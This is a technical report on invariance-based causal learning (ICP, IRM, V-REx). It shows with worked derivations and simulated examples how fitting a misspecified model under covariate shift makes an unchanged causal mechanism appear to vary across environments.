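# How a misspecified model makes an unchanged causal mechanism look non-invariant under covariate shift

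## Environments, causal mechanisms and the methods that look for invariance

Invariance-based learning is a family of methods in statistics and machine learning that use data from several sources to separate causes from mere correlates. They assume that if one thing causes another, the relationship between them should look the same in every hospital, country or laboratory, whereas a coincidental correlation will usually change. A model that relies only on the stable relationships has a better chance of predicting well in a new place, and scientists can treat those relationships as possibly causal.

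*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual illustration, in which a neural network learns to tell pictures of cows from pictures of camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network can do well by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach. When all the pictures are pooled, it is hard to see why grass should be a worse clue than the animal's shape. But if the pictures come from two countries, and cows stand on grass 80% of the time in one and 90% of the time in the other, then the link between grass and cows varies while the link between shape and cows does not. That is a reason to stop using grass as a clue. The common practice of shuffling all the data together discards this information.

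### The basic terms

An *environment* is one such data source, with its own joint distribution of the inputs $X$ and the target $Y$. The *causal features*, $X_C$, are the inputs that are direct causes of the target, and the *causal mechanism* is the rule that produces the target from them. In the form that Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, use, every environment $e$ obeys

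$$Y = m(X_C) + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}_e[\varepsilon \mid X_C] = 0,$$

where $m$ is a fixed function and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Neither $m$ nor the set $C$ carries an index for the environment, and that is the substantive assumption. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, calls it modularity and spells out what it permits: an environment may interfere with the causes of $Y$, and so move their distribution, but it may not touch the equation that generates $Y$.

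A *spurious feature* predicts the target without causing it. The clearest case is an effect of the target, and Arjovsky and colleagues give a small example. Let $X_1$ be Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, let $Y$ equal $X_1$ plus independent noise of the same variance, and let $X_2$ equal $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. So $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. In two environments, with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$, a regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone has slope 1, while a regression on $X_2$ alone has slope 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second. A regression on both inputs puts nearly all its weight on the effect. When $\sigma^2 = 10$, the coefficients are 0.91 on $X_2$ and 0.09 on $X_1$, and including $X_2$ cuts the mean squared error from 10 to about 0.9. But this regression is useless in a third environment where someone sets $X_2$ to a million by hand.

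*Covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of the inputs while the distribution of the target given those inputs stays the same. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives the example of a study that selects its sample based on the inputs and not the outcome. Whether a shift is a covariate shift depends on which variables are used as inputs. If they include an effect of $Y$, then intervening on that effect changes the distribution of $Y$ given all the inputs, even though the mechanism for $Y$ is unchanged. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) therefore distinguishes the assumption of a fixed relationship between inputs and target from the assumption of a fixed mechanism. This report concerns covariate shift in the causal features $X_C$, where the distribution of $X_C$ differs between environments but $Y$ responds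 to $X_C$ in the same way in all of them.

Then there is the model that somebody fits. A learning method chooses from a *predictor class* $\mathcal{F}$, for example all straight lines or all neural networks of a certain size. The *risk* of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there, $R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_e[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, and the *best-in-class predictor* is the member of $\mathcal{F}$ with the lowest risk in that environment:

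$$f_e^* = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} R_e(f).$$

With squared error and no restriction on $\mathcal{F}$, this is the conditional mean of $Y$ given the inputs. With a restricted class, it is the function in the class closest to that conditional mean, in average squared error over that environment's inputs. It is a property of the population, so it does not depend on sample size. *Assumption Lean Regression* (Berk, Buja and colleagues, 2018) stresses that a best-fitting line exists whether or not the true relationship is linear. This requires only finite second moments and inputs that are not perfectly collinear.

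*Misspecification* means that $\mathcal{F}$ does not contain $m$, the true conditional mean given the causal features. *Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) defines the term through its consequence, calling a fitted quantity, such as a slope, well-specified if its value does not depend on the distribution of the inputs.

### What stays the same, and how much of it

The invariance property comes in more than one strength. In its full form, the whole conditional distribution of the target given its causes is the same in every environment:

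$$P_e(Y \mid X_C = x) = P_{e'}(Y \mid X_C = x) \quad \text{for all environments } e, e'.$$

In other words, once you know the causes of $Y$, knowing which environment an observation came from gives you no more information about $Y$. The equation applies only to values of $x$ in the *overlap*, the region where both environments have data. Patel notes that where an environment has no data, its conditional distribution could be anything.

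The weaker form requires only that the fitted coefficients agree, sometimes together with the error variance. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, give an example where $Y = 2X + N$ in one environment and $Y = 2X + M$ in the other, and the noises $N$ and $M$ have the same mean and variance but different higher moments. The coefficients and the error variance match, but the conditional distributions differ. In the chain from $X_1$ to $Y$ to $X_2$, the slope on $X_1$ is 1 in both environments, but the noise in $Y$ is twice as large in one of them. The conditional *mean* of $Y$ given its cause is the same across environments in both examples, which makes equality of conditional means a useful intermediate condition.

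Differing coefficients are safe evidence of differing mechanisms only when the predictor class contains $m$. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*, study linear models and find that when $Y$ given the inputs is Gaussian with a linear mean and constant variance, equal coefficients and equal risks together are equivalent to invariance of that full conditional distribution. If $m$ is curved and the class contains only straight lines, the best line depends on where the inputs fall, so it can differ across environments even when the distribution of $Y$ given its causes is the same in all of them.

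So the invariance property belongs to the true conditional distribution, which nobody observes. A method instead examines a model fitted from $\mathcal{F}$. The three methods below use the fitted model at different steps.

### Invariant causal prediction

Invariant causal prediction (ICP), which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015), aims to find the causes themselves. It takes every subset $S$ of the inputs, tests at level $\alpha$ (say 5%) whether $Y$ given $X_S$ is invariant across environments, and returns $\hat{S}$, the inputs common to all the subsets that the test accepts. The attraction is a coverage guarantee:

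$$P(\hat{S} \subseteq C) \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

The true set of causes $C$ is invariant, so a valid test accepts it with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. Whenever $C$ is accepted, the intersection of the accepted sets cannot contain anything outside $C$. This limits the probability of false discoveries but doesn't ensure that ICP finds every cause. With a single environment, there is nothing to compare, so the empty set is accepted and ICP identifies no causes. Patel proves that with sufficiently varied environments, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the direct causes of $Y$ and none of its descendants, so their intersection is $C$.

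The predictor class enters through the regression used in the test. Peters and colleagues mostly work with linear models and offer two versions of the test. One fits a linear regression on all environments but one, predicts the one left out, and checks whether the prediction errors are larger than expected by chance. The other fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the means and variances of the residuals between environments. Both tests are valid if the mechanism is linear. If it isn't, they may reject $C$ itself, in which case the premise of the one-line proof fails. Heinze-Deml and colleagues state that the coverage guarantee is then lost.

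Their remedy is to test conditional independence with flexible regressions or kernel methods. This allows a wider class of models but still requires assuming one. They cite Shah and Peters's result that no useful test of conditional independence controls its error rate without some assumption about the data, and they note that all the tests they try assume the dependence on the inputs is "simple" in one way or another.

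### Invariant risk minimization

ICP needs a list of candidate causes, which is awkward when the inputs are pixels. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the proposal of Arjovsky and colleagues, instead learns a representation $\Phi$ of the inputs such that one and the same predictor $w$ on top of it is optimal in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R_e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } e.$$

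A representation that passes on only the shape of the animal can meet the constraint. One that passes on the grass cannot, since the best use of grass differs between the two countries. The problem is bilevel, meaning that each constraint is itself an optimization, and that makes it hard to solve. Practitioners therefore mostly use a substitute, IRMv1, in which $\Phi$ is the whole predictor and $w$ shrinks to a single number fixed at 1:

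$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1}\, R_e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

The gradient measures whether scaling all the predictions up or down a little would lower the risk in environment $e$. If it would, the predictor is not optimal there, and the objective adds a penalty with weight $\lambda$. For squared error the penalty is $4\,(\mathbb{E}_e[\Phi(X)(Y - \Phi(X))])^2$, which is zero when the product of prediction and residual averages to zero. A predictor that always outputs zero also has zero penalty, so only its risk adds to the objective.

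In IRM, the function class that matters most is the one $w$ is chosen from. If $w$ can be any function, then under squared error the constraint requires the conditional mean of $Y$ given $\Phi(X)$ to be the same in every environment, at least where the representations overlap. Similarly, *Against All Likelihood* (2026) shows that for classification with cross-entropy loss and an unrestricted $w$, IRM reduces to a statement of conditional independence. If $w$ is linear and $\Phi$ only selects inputs, the same constraint becomes equality of regression coefficients, as Zhang and colleagues observe. The meaning of "optimal in every environment" therefore depends on the class. Arjovsky and colleagues were aware of this and left larger classes for $w$ to future work. Their proof that invariance across enough varied training environments extends to all environments covers only the linear case. *Robust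 Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) reports that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve the intended invariance.

### Variance risk extrapolation

Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx), from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, drops the inner optimization and compares only the risks. For a fitted function $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ it minimizes

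$$\sum_e R_e(f_\theta) + \beta \, \mathrm{Var}\big(\{R_e(f_\theta)\}_e\big).$$

At $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary training on the pooled environments. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on equalizing the risks, even if that means doing worse in an easy environment. A classifier that relies on grass makes fewer mistakes on cows where 90% of them stand on grass than where 80% do, so its risks differ, while a classifier that uses the true mechanism makes only the errors caused by noise. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proves that in a linear system with squared error, a linear predictor with equal risks across three distinct interventions on each input must have the causal coefficients. The proof assumes the noise is equally large in every environment. In the chain example the noise differs, so the causal predictor has risk 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

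Here the class enters through $f_\theta$ itself. For squared error and a predictor that uses only the causal features, the risk splits into two parts:

$$R_e(f_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_e[\varepsilon^2] + \mathbb{E}_e\big[(m(X_C) - f_\theta(X_C))^2\big].$$

If the class contains $m$, some choice of $\theta$ removes the misfit term in every environment. Otherwise, some misfit remains, and its size in each environment is an average over the distribution of the causal features there. V-REx cannot separate this misfit from noise, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

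### When the class is wrong and the causes move

Covariate shift does little harm to a correctly specified model with plenty of data, since the same function is best everywhere; *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) attributes the serious problem to misspecified models. Invariance methods rely on differences between environments, including shifts in the causal features. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in the dialogue that closes their paper, where the target is $Y = X^2$ and $X$ is Gaussian with mean zero and a variance that depends on the environment. The only linear rule that is invariant across environments always predicts zero, although $X$ is the sole cause of $Y$ and the mechanism never changes. *Apparent non-invariance* here means a difference between environments in the best-in-class predictor that arises although the mechanism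 is unchanged. The question is whether it leads ICP, IRM and V-REx to reject a true cause or favor a spurious feature that happens to look steadier, and whether anyone could tell from the output if the model fits badly or the mechanism really did change.

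## A curved cause fitted with a straight line

The smallest example of apparent non-invariance needs one cause, one target and a mechanism that bends a little. Let

$$X \sim N(\mu,\ 0.5), \qquad Y = X + \tfrac{1}{2}X^2 + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon) = 0.5,$$

where 0.5 is the variance of $X$, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of $X$. Environments differ only in $\mu$, the value around which the causal feature is centred, so this is pure covariate shift. The predictor class consists of all straight lines $a + bx$. None of them equals the conditional mean $m(x) = x + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2$, so the class is misspecified.

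### Two environments, two lines

To find the best line, write $X = \mu + Z$, where $Z$ is normal with mean zero and variance 0.5. Substituting this into the mechanism gives

$$Y = \big(\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}\mu^2\big) + (1+\mu)Z + \tfrac{1}{2}Z^2 + \varepsilon.$$

The slope of the best line is $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)/\mathrm{Var}(X)$. The noise adds nothing to the covariance because it is independent of $X$. The squared term adds nothing either, because $\mathrm{Cov}(Z, Z^2) = \mathbb{E}[Z^3]$, which is zero for a distribution symmetric around zero. That leaves $(1+\mu)\mathrm{Var}(Z)$, and since $X$ and $Z$ have the same variance, the slope is

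$$b = 1 + \mu.$$

A least-squares line passes through the point of means. The mean of $Y$ is $\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}\mu^2 + 0.25$, so the intercept is

$$a = \mu + \tfrac{1}{2}\mu^2 + 0.25 - (1+\mu)\mu = 0.25 - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu^2.$$

Subtracting the line from $Y$ leaves $\tfrac{1}{2}Z^2 - 0.25 + \varepsilon$. Since $Z$ is normal with variance 0.5, the variance of $Z^2$ is $2 \times 0.5^2 = 0.5$. The curvature therefore contributes $\tfrac{1}{4} \times 0.5 = 0.125$ to the residual variance, and the noise contributes 0.5. The total is 0.625 for every $\mu$.

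Now take one environment with $\mu = 0$ and another with $\mu = 2$, with equally many observations from each.

| Data | Best line | Mean squared error on the same data |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu = 0$ | $0.25 + x$ | 0.625 |
| $\mu = 2$ | $-1.75 + 3x$ | 0.625 |
| Both, pooled | $0.25 + 2x$ | 1.125 |

The mechanism is the same in both environments, but the two separate regressions make it look as if it has changed. An analyst who ran them would conclude that the effect of $X$ is three times as large in the second environment as in the first. The residuals are equally large in both, so neither line appears to fit worse than the other. Each line also predicts poorly in the other environment, where its mean squared error is 6.625.

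The pooled line's residuals have mean zero and variance 1.125 in both environments, although they trend downwards with $x$ in the first and upwards in the second. Peters and colleagues offer two tests for ICP. The one that compares residual means and variances would find no difference here, but the one that predicts each environment from the other would reject $X$, the only cause. The means and variances agree because the environments happen to have equal sample sizes and equal input variances.

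### The slope as an average derivative

The derivative of the mechanism is $m'(x) = 1 + x$. Its average over inputs with mean $\mu$ is $1 + \mu$, which is also the slope of the best line. For normal inputs this always happens. Stein's lemma, a standard identity for the normal distribution, states that

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X, m(X)) = \mathrm{Var}(X)\,\mathbb{E}[m'(X)]$$

for any differentiable $m$ that does not grow too fast. The proof is an integration by parts. The normal density $\varphi$ with variance $\sigma^2$ satisfies $(x-\mu)\varphi(x) = -\sigma^2\varphi'(x)$, so

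$$\int (x-\mu)\,m(x)\,\varphi(x)\,dx = -\sigma^2\!\int m(x)\,\varphi'(x)\,dx = \sigma^2\!\int m'(x)\,\varphi(x)\,dx.$$

Dividing by the variance gives the slope in environment $e$:

$$b_e = \mathbb{E}_e[m'(X)].$$

With several jointly normal inputs, the vector of fitted slopes is the average gradient, $\mathbb{E}_e[\nabla m(X)]$. The gradient at each point is part of the mechanism and does not change, but its average depends on the distribution of the inputs.

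Inputs that are not normal change the weights and little else. For any single input with finite variance and a smooth mechanism,

$$b_e = \int m'(t)\,w_e(t)\,dt, \qquad w_e(t) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_e\big[(X-\mu_e)\,\mathbf{1}\{X>t\}\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_e(X)},$$

where $\mu_e$ is the mean of $X$ in the environment and $\mathbf{1}\{X>t\}$ equals 1 when $X$ exceeds $t$ and 0 otherwise. The weights are never negative and integrate to one. If $X$ is uniform on an interval, they form a parabola that peaks in the middle and falls to zero at the ends.

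So the slope stays the same in three situations:

- The mechanism is linear. Then $m'$ is constant and every average of it is the same.
- The inputs have the same distribution in both environments.
- The two averages happen to coincide. Take the quadratic mechanism again and change the variance of $X$ but not its mean. The slope remains $1 + \mu$, while the intercept rises by half the increase in variance. Slope and intercept can even coincide together: with $m(x) = x + \sin x$ and normal inputs of equal variance, centred at $\pi/2$ in one environment and $5\pi/2$ in the other, the best line is identical.

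The fitted slope can change even when the mean of $X$ does not. If $m(x) = x^3$ and $X$ is normal with mean zero, the average derivative is $3\sigma^2$, so doubling the variance doubles the slope.

Berk and colleagues describe how this could mislead an analyst who models income as a function of education for women and men in one industry. Suppose income responds to education along the same curve for both sexes, but their education levels are distributed differently. An analyst who fits straight lines finds different slopes and adds an interaction between gender and education to the model. The interaction reflects the different distributions of education, so the usual interpretation, that employers reward women's education differently, would be wrong. Berk and colleagues make the same point about randomized trials of a subsidy for higher education in two places. If people in the two places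 start from different levels of schooling, the subsidy can appear to work better in one place even if the returns to education follow the same curve in both.

### Well-specification is an invariance condition

*Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) generalizes the example to least squares. Among joint distributions that share one conditional mean function, the coefficients of the best linear fit depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if that function is nonlinear. A linear mean gives the same line for every input distribution. For any nonlinear mean, some change in the input distribution will move the coefficients, though not every change will, as the coincidences above show.

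A short calculation gives the size of the movement. Let $b_0$ be the vector of best coefficients in environment 0, intercept included, and let $\eta_0(X) = m(X) - b_0^\top X$ be what the fit leaves over, with a constant 1 as the first entry of $X$. In environment 0 this leftover is uncorrelated with every input, because least squares makes it so. In environment 1 it need not be, and the coefficients there are

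$$b_1 = b_0 + \mathbb{E}_1[XX^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_1[X\,\eta_0(X)].$$

The second term is the apparent non-invariance. In the quadratic example, the leftover is $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 - 0.25$. It has no linear trend around $x = 0$, but around $x = 2$ it rises with an average slope of 2, which equals the difference between the two fitted slopes. *Bias-Aware External-Model-Assisted Inference in High-Dimensional Regression* (2026) finds that the same cross-term is generally non-zero when the covariance matrix of normal inputs changes.

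The proposition is the least-squares case of the definition of well-specification that Buja and colleagues give in the second part of their work. They treat a fitted quantity $\theta$ as a function of two things, the conditional distribution of the target and the distribution of the inputs, and call it well-specified for a given conditional distribution if

$$\theta\big(P(Y \mid X),\, P(X)\big) = \theta\big(P(Y \mid X),\, P'(X)\big)$$

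for all acceptable input distributions $P$ and $P'$, where "acceptable" excludes cases such as perfectly collinear inputs. This is already an invariance condition. It requires the same number from every environment that shares the conditional distribution, including environments that nobody has observed.

Invariance-based methods use the fitted quantity to draw conclusions about the conditional distribution. But a misspecified quantity also depends on the covariate distribution, so a difference between environments can come from either one. Buja and colleagues connect this to ICP, which they describe as essentially a way to find well-specified quantities. On that reading, a rejection means that the slope is a poor summary of the relationship, which may or may not be because $X$ is not the cause.

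Being well-specified is a property of a particular quantity and a particular conditional distribution, so some parts of a regression can be well-specified while others are not. Least-squares slopes need only a linear conditional mean, even if the noise is not normal or its variance changes with $x$. The correlation coefficient is well-specified only when the conditional mean is constant, which makes the correlation zero. Even when the mechanism is linear, spreading out the inputs raises the correlation.

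Buja and colleagues also write that "Well-specification is never a fact, only degrees of misspecification are." If so, a test for exact equality of coefficients will, given enough data, reject the true causes in any pair of environments whose inputs differ in a way that changes the best-fitting coefficients.

Ghanem and Kuffner (2019), in *Discussion*, a comment on the two papers, give a version from causal inference without a fitted line. Suppose experimenters assign a treatment at random in several places, and its effect on a person with background characteristics $z$ is the same everywhere. The average treatment effect in a place is this effect averaged over the $z$ of its inhabitants, so it varies from place to place. Each experiment estimates its own average correctly, but none of the averages carries over to the other places. The effect at a given $z$ corresponds to $m'(x)$, and the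 average treatment effect corresponds to the slope.

### Narrow ranges and many inputs

Even a careful analyst can miss the curvature. Buja and colleagues warn in Part I that misspecification depends on the range of the inputs, since almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. Two studies that each cover a short stretch can both get a good linear fit and still estimate different slopes.

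In the quadratic example, if the variance of $X$ is $v$ instead of 0.5, the curvature adds $v^2/2$ to the residual variance. With $v = 0.05$ that is 0.00125, compared with a noise variance of 0.5. The slopes are still 1 and 3. With 200 observations in each environment, the standard error of the difference between the slopes is about 0.32, so the difference of 2 is clear. But an analyst who adds a squared term within one environment will usually fail to detect the curvature, because the coefficient is 0.5 and its standard error is about 0.71. Reducing the variance of $X$ therefore hides the misfit within each environment but leaves the difference between the slopes unchanged. The two environments also no longer overlap, since their centres are about nine standard deviations apart, so one curved mechanism and two different linear mechanisms fit the data almost equally well.

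With several inputs, the cause of a difference in slopes is harder to trace. Let $m(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_1x_2$ with normal inputs. The fitted slope on $x_1$ equals the average derivative with respect to $x_1$, which is $1 + \mathbb{E}[X_2]$. The slope therefore changes when the mean of $x_2$ changes, even if the distribution of $x_1$ is the same in both environments, and checking $x_1$ alone will not reveal the shift responsible.

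Inspecting each input separately may not help either. Let $m(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2^2$, where both inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. The average derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $2\rho$, so the fitted slope on $x_2$ is $+1$ where $\rho = 0.5$ and $-1$ where $\rho = -0.5$. The means, variances and histograms of the inputs are identical in the two environments, yet the fitted effects have opposite signs. Buja and colleagues call such differences virtually undiagnosable across studies that report only descriptive statistics for one variable at a time. Berk and colleagues add that diagnosis becomes nearly impossible when there are more inputs than observations.

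Even without covariate shift, a curved mechanism makes the fitted line depend on which inputs happen to be sampled. Two samples from the same environment would therefore give different lines even if there were no noise in $Y$. In the quadratic example with $n$ observations, the variance of the estimated slope is approximately $2.25/n$, of which $1/n$ comes from the noise and $1.25/n$ from the curvature. The textbook formula, which assumes a correct model, gives only $1.25/n$ in total. (This equals the curvature part only by coincidence.) A nominal 5% test for equal slopes that uses the textbook formula would reject about 14% of the time, even when the environments are identical.

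This second problem has a well-known remedy. White (1980), in *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions*, treated the fitted line as an approximation to an unknown function, and Buja and colleagues credit him with showing that the "sandwich" standard error remains correct in large samples when the mean is nonlinear. It estimates

$$\mathbb{E}[XX^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\delta^2 XX^\top]\,\mathbb{E}[XX^\top]^{-1},$$

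where $\delta$ is the full residual, misfit and noise together. In their regression of homelessness on neighbourhood characteristics in 505 Los Angeles census tracts, the sandwich standard error for the percentage of industrial lots is 1.84 times the textbook one, and the $t$-statistic drops from 2.8 to 1.5. Some of that may come from noise of unequal variance, which the formula also covers. The sandwich estimator puts correct error bars around each environment's own line. It does nothing to bring the lines of two environments together, and a slope of 1 with an honest error bar still disagrees with a slope of 3.

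### Logistic regression

Classification has the same problem. Logistic regression models the log-odds of $Y = 1$ as a linear function of the inputs. Buja and colleagues show that its coefficients are well-specified exactly when the true log-odds are linear. Because the probability of $Y = 1$ determines the whole distribution of a binary target, this condition means that the entire model is correct.

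Three input values are enough for an exact example. Suppose the true log-odds at $x$ are again $x + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2$, which gives 0, 1.5 and 4 at $x = 0$, 1 and 2. The probabilities of $Y = 1$ are then about 0.50, 0.82 and 0.98. In one environment $X$ takes only the values 0 and 1, and in the other only 1 and 2. A logistic regression with an intercept can match any two of these probabilities perfectly, so it fits each environment exactly, with a slope of 1.5 in the first and 2.5 in the second. Both models give the correct probability at $x = 1$, the only point where the environments overlap.

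### Weighting, and what theory adds

Statisticians who work on covariate shift usually aim instead to predict well in a target population using labelled data from a source population. Their results are still relevant to invariance because they also depend on whether the predictor class contains the true function.

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, studied the effect of weighting each observation before fitting. If the model is misspecified, the best weight in large samples is the density ratio, which is the density of the inputs in the target population divided by their density in the source, while if the model is correct, it is best not to weight. For moderate samples, the best weights lie somewhere between these two, and he selects them with an information criterion.

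In the quadratic example, the density ratio that carries data from $\mu = 0$ to $\mu = 2$ is $e^{4x-4}$. Weighting by this ratio makes least squares on the first environment estimate the second environment's line, with slope 3, but it also increases the variance. The average squared weight is $e^8$, about 2,981, so by the usual rule of thumb some 3,000 weighted observations carry as much information as one unweighted observation. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) builds on a common compromise, which raises the ratio to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In the quadratic example, the weighted fit then estimates a slope of $1 + 2\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the loss of information falls from a factor of about 3,000 to about 7, but the fit estimates a slope of 2, which is right for neither environment. The paper also proves that when the linear model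 is correct, the target coefficients are the same for every $\lambda$, so weighting only adds variance.

*Data-Adaptive Integration with External Summary Data for Outcome Mean Estimation* (2025) combines a sample with summary statistics from another population. Misspecification can make the two sets of regression coefficients differ, and weighting the sample by the density ratio brings them back into agreement. The same weighting can also be used to diagnose misspecification.

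In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) strengthen Shimodaira's result for correct models, which compared unweighted fitting only with other weighted fits. They prove that no method beats plain maximum likelihood, fitted to the source data, by more than a constant factor. For linear regression with $d$ standard normal inputs in the source, and target inputs with mean vector $\alpha$ and variance $\sigma^2$ each, the excess error in the target is of order $(\|\alpha\|^2 + \sigma^2 d)/n$, up to a logarithmic factor. A large shift slows learning, but the error still goes to zero as $n$ grows. In the quadratic example, by contrast, the line fitted at $\mu = 0$ has an excess error of 6 at $\mu = 2$ however much data there is. Ge and colleagues confirm that under misspecification, plain maximum likelihood can converge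 to the wrong answer where the weighted version converges to the right one. Their guarantee for weighting requires a bounded density ratio, which two normal distributions with different means and equal variances don't have.

They also argue that correct specification is becoming the relevant case, because modern models are so expressive that they contain the truth approximately. That is a fair point against taking straight lines too seriously, but "approximately" carries a lot of weight in it. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, study classes that are only slightly wrong. They assume that some predictor in the class is within $\epsilon$ of the true mean at every input, and that the target density is nowhere more than $C$ times the source density. Least squares then has a squared error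 in the target of at most order

$$C\epsilon^2 + \frac{C\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, for a finite class with $|\mathcal{F}|$ members. The second term vanishes with more data. The first does not, and they construct cases in which least squares really does incur it, although the class contains a predictor whose error is only $\epsilon^2$.

Their construction works roughly as follows, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $C = 10$. One predictor is off by 0.1 everywhere, so its mean squared error is 0.01. Another is exactly right on 90% of the source inputs and off by slightly less than 0.316 on the other 10%, so its mean squared error is slightly less than 0.01. Least squares picks the second. If all the target inputs fall in that 10%, its mean squared error there is nearly 0.1, almost ten times that of the first predictor. A small misfit can therefore produce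 a large difference between environments if one of them is concentrated on inputs that are rare in the other.

Amortila and colleagues avoid the factor $C$ by comparing two candidate predictors only at inputs where their predictions differ by more than about $3\epsilon$. Tiny improvements over most of the range then no longer outweigh a large error in a small region, and the remaining error is of order $\epsilon^2$ whatever the shift. The guarantee is useful only if some predictor in the class has a tolerable error at every input. For the quadratic mechanism on the range from $-1$ to 3, the line with the smallest maximum error is $0.5 + 2x$, which is never more than 1 away from the curve. This line depends on the range of the inputs but not on their distribution within it, and it differs from the least-squares line in each environment.

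## Linear causal discovery on two simulated graphs

A linear version of ICP that compares slopes rejects $X$ in the quadratic example and, because $X$ is the only input, returns no causes. With more inputs, some other set may pass the test in place of the true causes. Heinze-Deml and colleagues simulate two small systems where this happens (their Examples 2 and 3). In Example 2, ICP returns an indirect cause of the target instead of the direct ones. In Example 3, it returns an effect of the target as a cause.

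In a causal graph, the *parents* of $Y$ are its direct causes, its *ancestors* are its direct and indirect causes, and its *descendants* are the variables it affects, directly or indirectly. In both examples, a number $E$ that differs between environments shifts the input $X_1$, and the noise terms $\eta$ are independent of each other and of $E$. We assume for now that data are unlimited and that the test compares both the fitted coefficients and the residuals between environments.

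### Example 2: an ancestor passes and the parents fail

The equations are

$$X_1 = E + \eta_1, \quad X_2 = \sqrt{3X_1 + \eta_2}, \quad X_3 = \sqrt{2X_1 + \eta_3}, \quad Y = X_2^2 - X_3^2 + \eta_Y.$$

The parents of $Y$ are $X_2$ and $X_3$, and $X_1$ affects $Y$ only through them. (The quantities under the roots must be positive, so take $X_1$ well above zero.) Squaring undoes the square roots:

$$Y = (3X_1 + \eta_2) - (2X_1 + \eta_3) + \eta_Y = X_1 + (\eta_2 - \eta_3 + \eta_Y).$$

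So $Y$ is exactly linear in $X_1$, with slope 1 and noise that has the same distribution in every environment. The set $\{X_1\}$ passes a linear test, although $X_1$ is not a parent of $Y$.

The parents, $\{X_2, X_3\}$, fail the invariance test. Suppose $X_1$ is around 12 in one environment and around 48 in the other, with little noise. Then $X_2$ is around 6 in the first and 12 in the second, and $X_3$ is around 4.9 and 9.8. The slopes of a linear regression on both parents are roughly the derivatives of $X_2^2 - X_3^2$ at those points, about 12 and $-9.8$ in the first environment and 24 and $-19.6$ in the second. Adding $X_1$ doesn't help, because $Y$ still depends on the squares of $X_2$ and $X_3$. Using $X_1$ with only one parent fails too. For example, the mean of $Y$ given $X_1$ and $X_2$ is $X_2^2 - 2X_1$, which a linear model can't represent. Only $\{X_1\}$ passes, so ICP returns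 it even though $X_1$ is not a direct cause, and the guarantee that the output contains only direct causes fails.

If the model class contained the squares, ICP would return the empty set, because the parents $\{X_2, X_3\}$ and the set $\{X_1\}$ would both pass and they share no variable. The environments disturb only $X_1$, which is too little variation to show whether $X_1$ acts on $Y$ directly. Under the misspecified linear model, ICP gives a definite answer even though these environments can't settle the question.

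Heinze-Deml and colleagues remark that this failure is arguably not too severe, since the output is still an ancestor of $Y$. That seems fair for predicting the effect of changing $X_1$, since raising $X_1$ by one unit raises $Y$ by one unit on average, as the fitted line predicts. But if somebody sets $X_2$ directly and leaves $X_1$ alone, $Y$ changes with the square of $X_2$, while the line predicts no change.

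### Example 3: an effect of the target passes

Example 3 uses the quadratic mechanism again and adds an effect of the target:

$$X_1 = E + \eta_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}X_1^2 + \eta_Y, \qquad X_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}X_1^2 - X_1 + Y + \eta_2.$$

All three noises are normal with mean zero and variance 0.5. The only parent of $Y$ is $X_1$, and $X_2$ is a descendant. Substituting the equation for $Y$ into the one for $X_2$ gives

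$$X_2 = X_1^2 + \eta_Y + \eta_2.$$

Anyone who knows $X_1$ and $X_2$ therefore knows the sum $\eta_Y + \eta_2 = X_2 - X_1^2$. The two noises have equal variance, so the best guess for $\eta_Y$ is half of that sum. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_1, X_2] = X_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}X_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(X_2 - X_1^2\big) = X_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}X_2.$$

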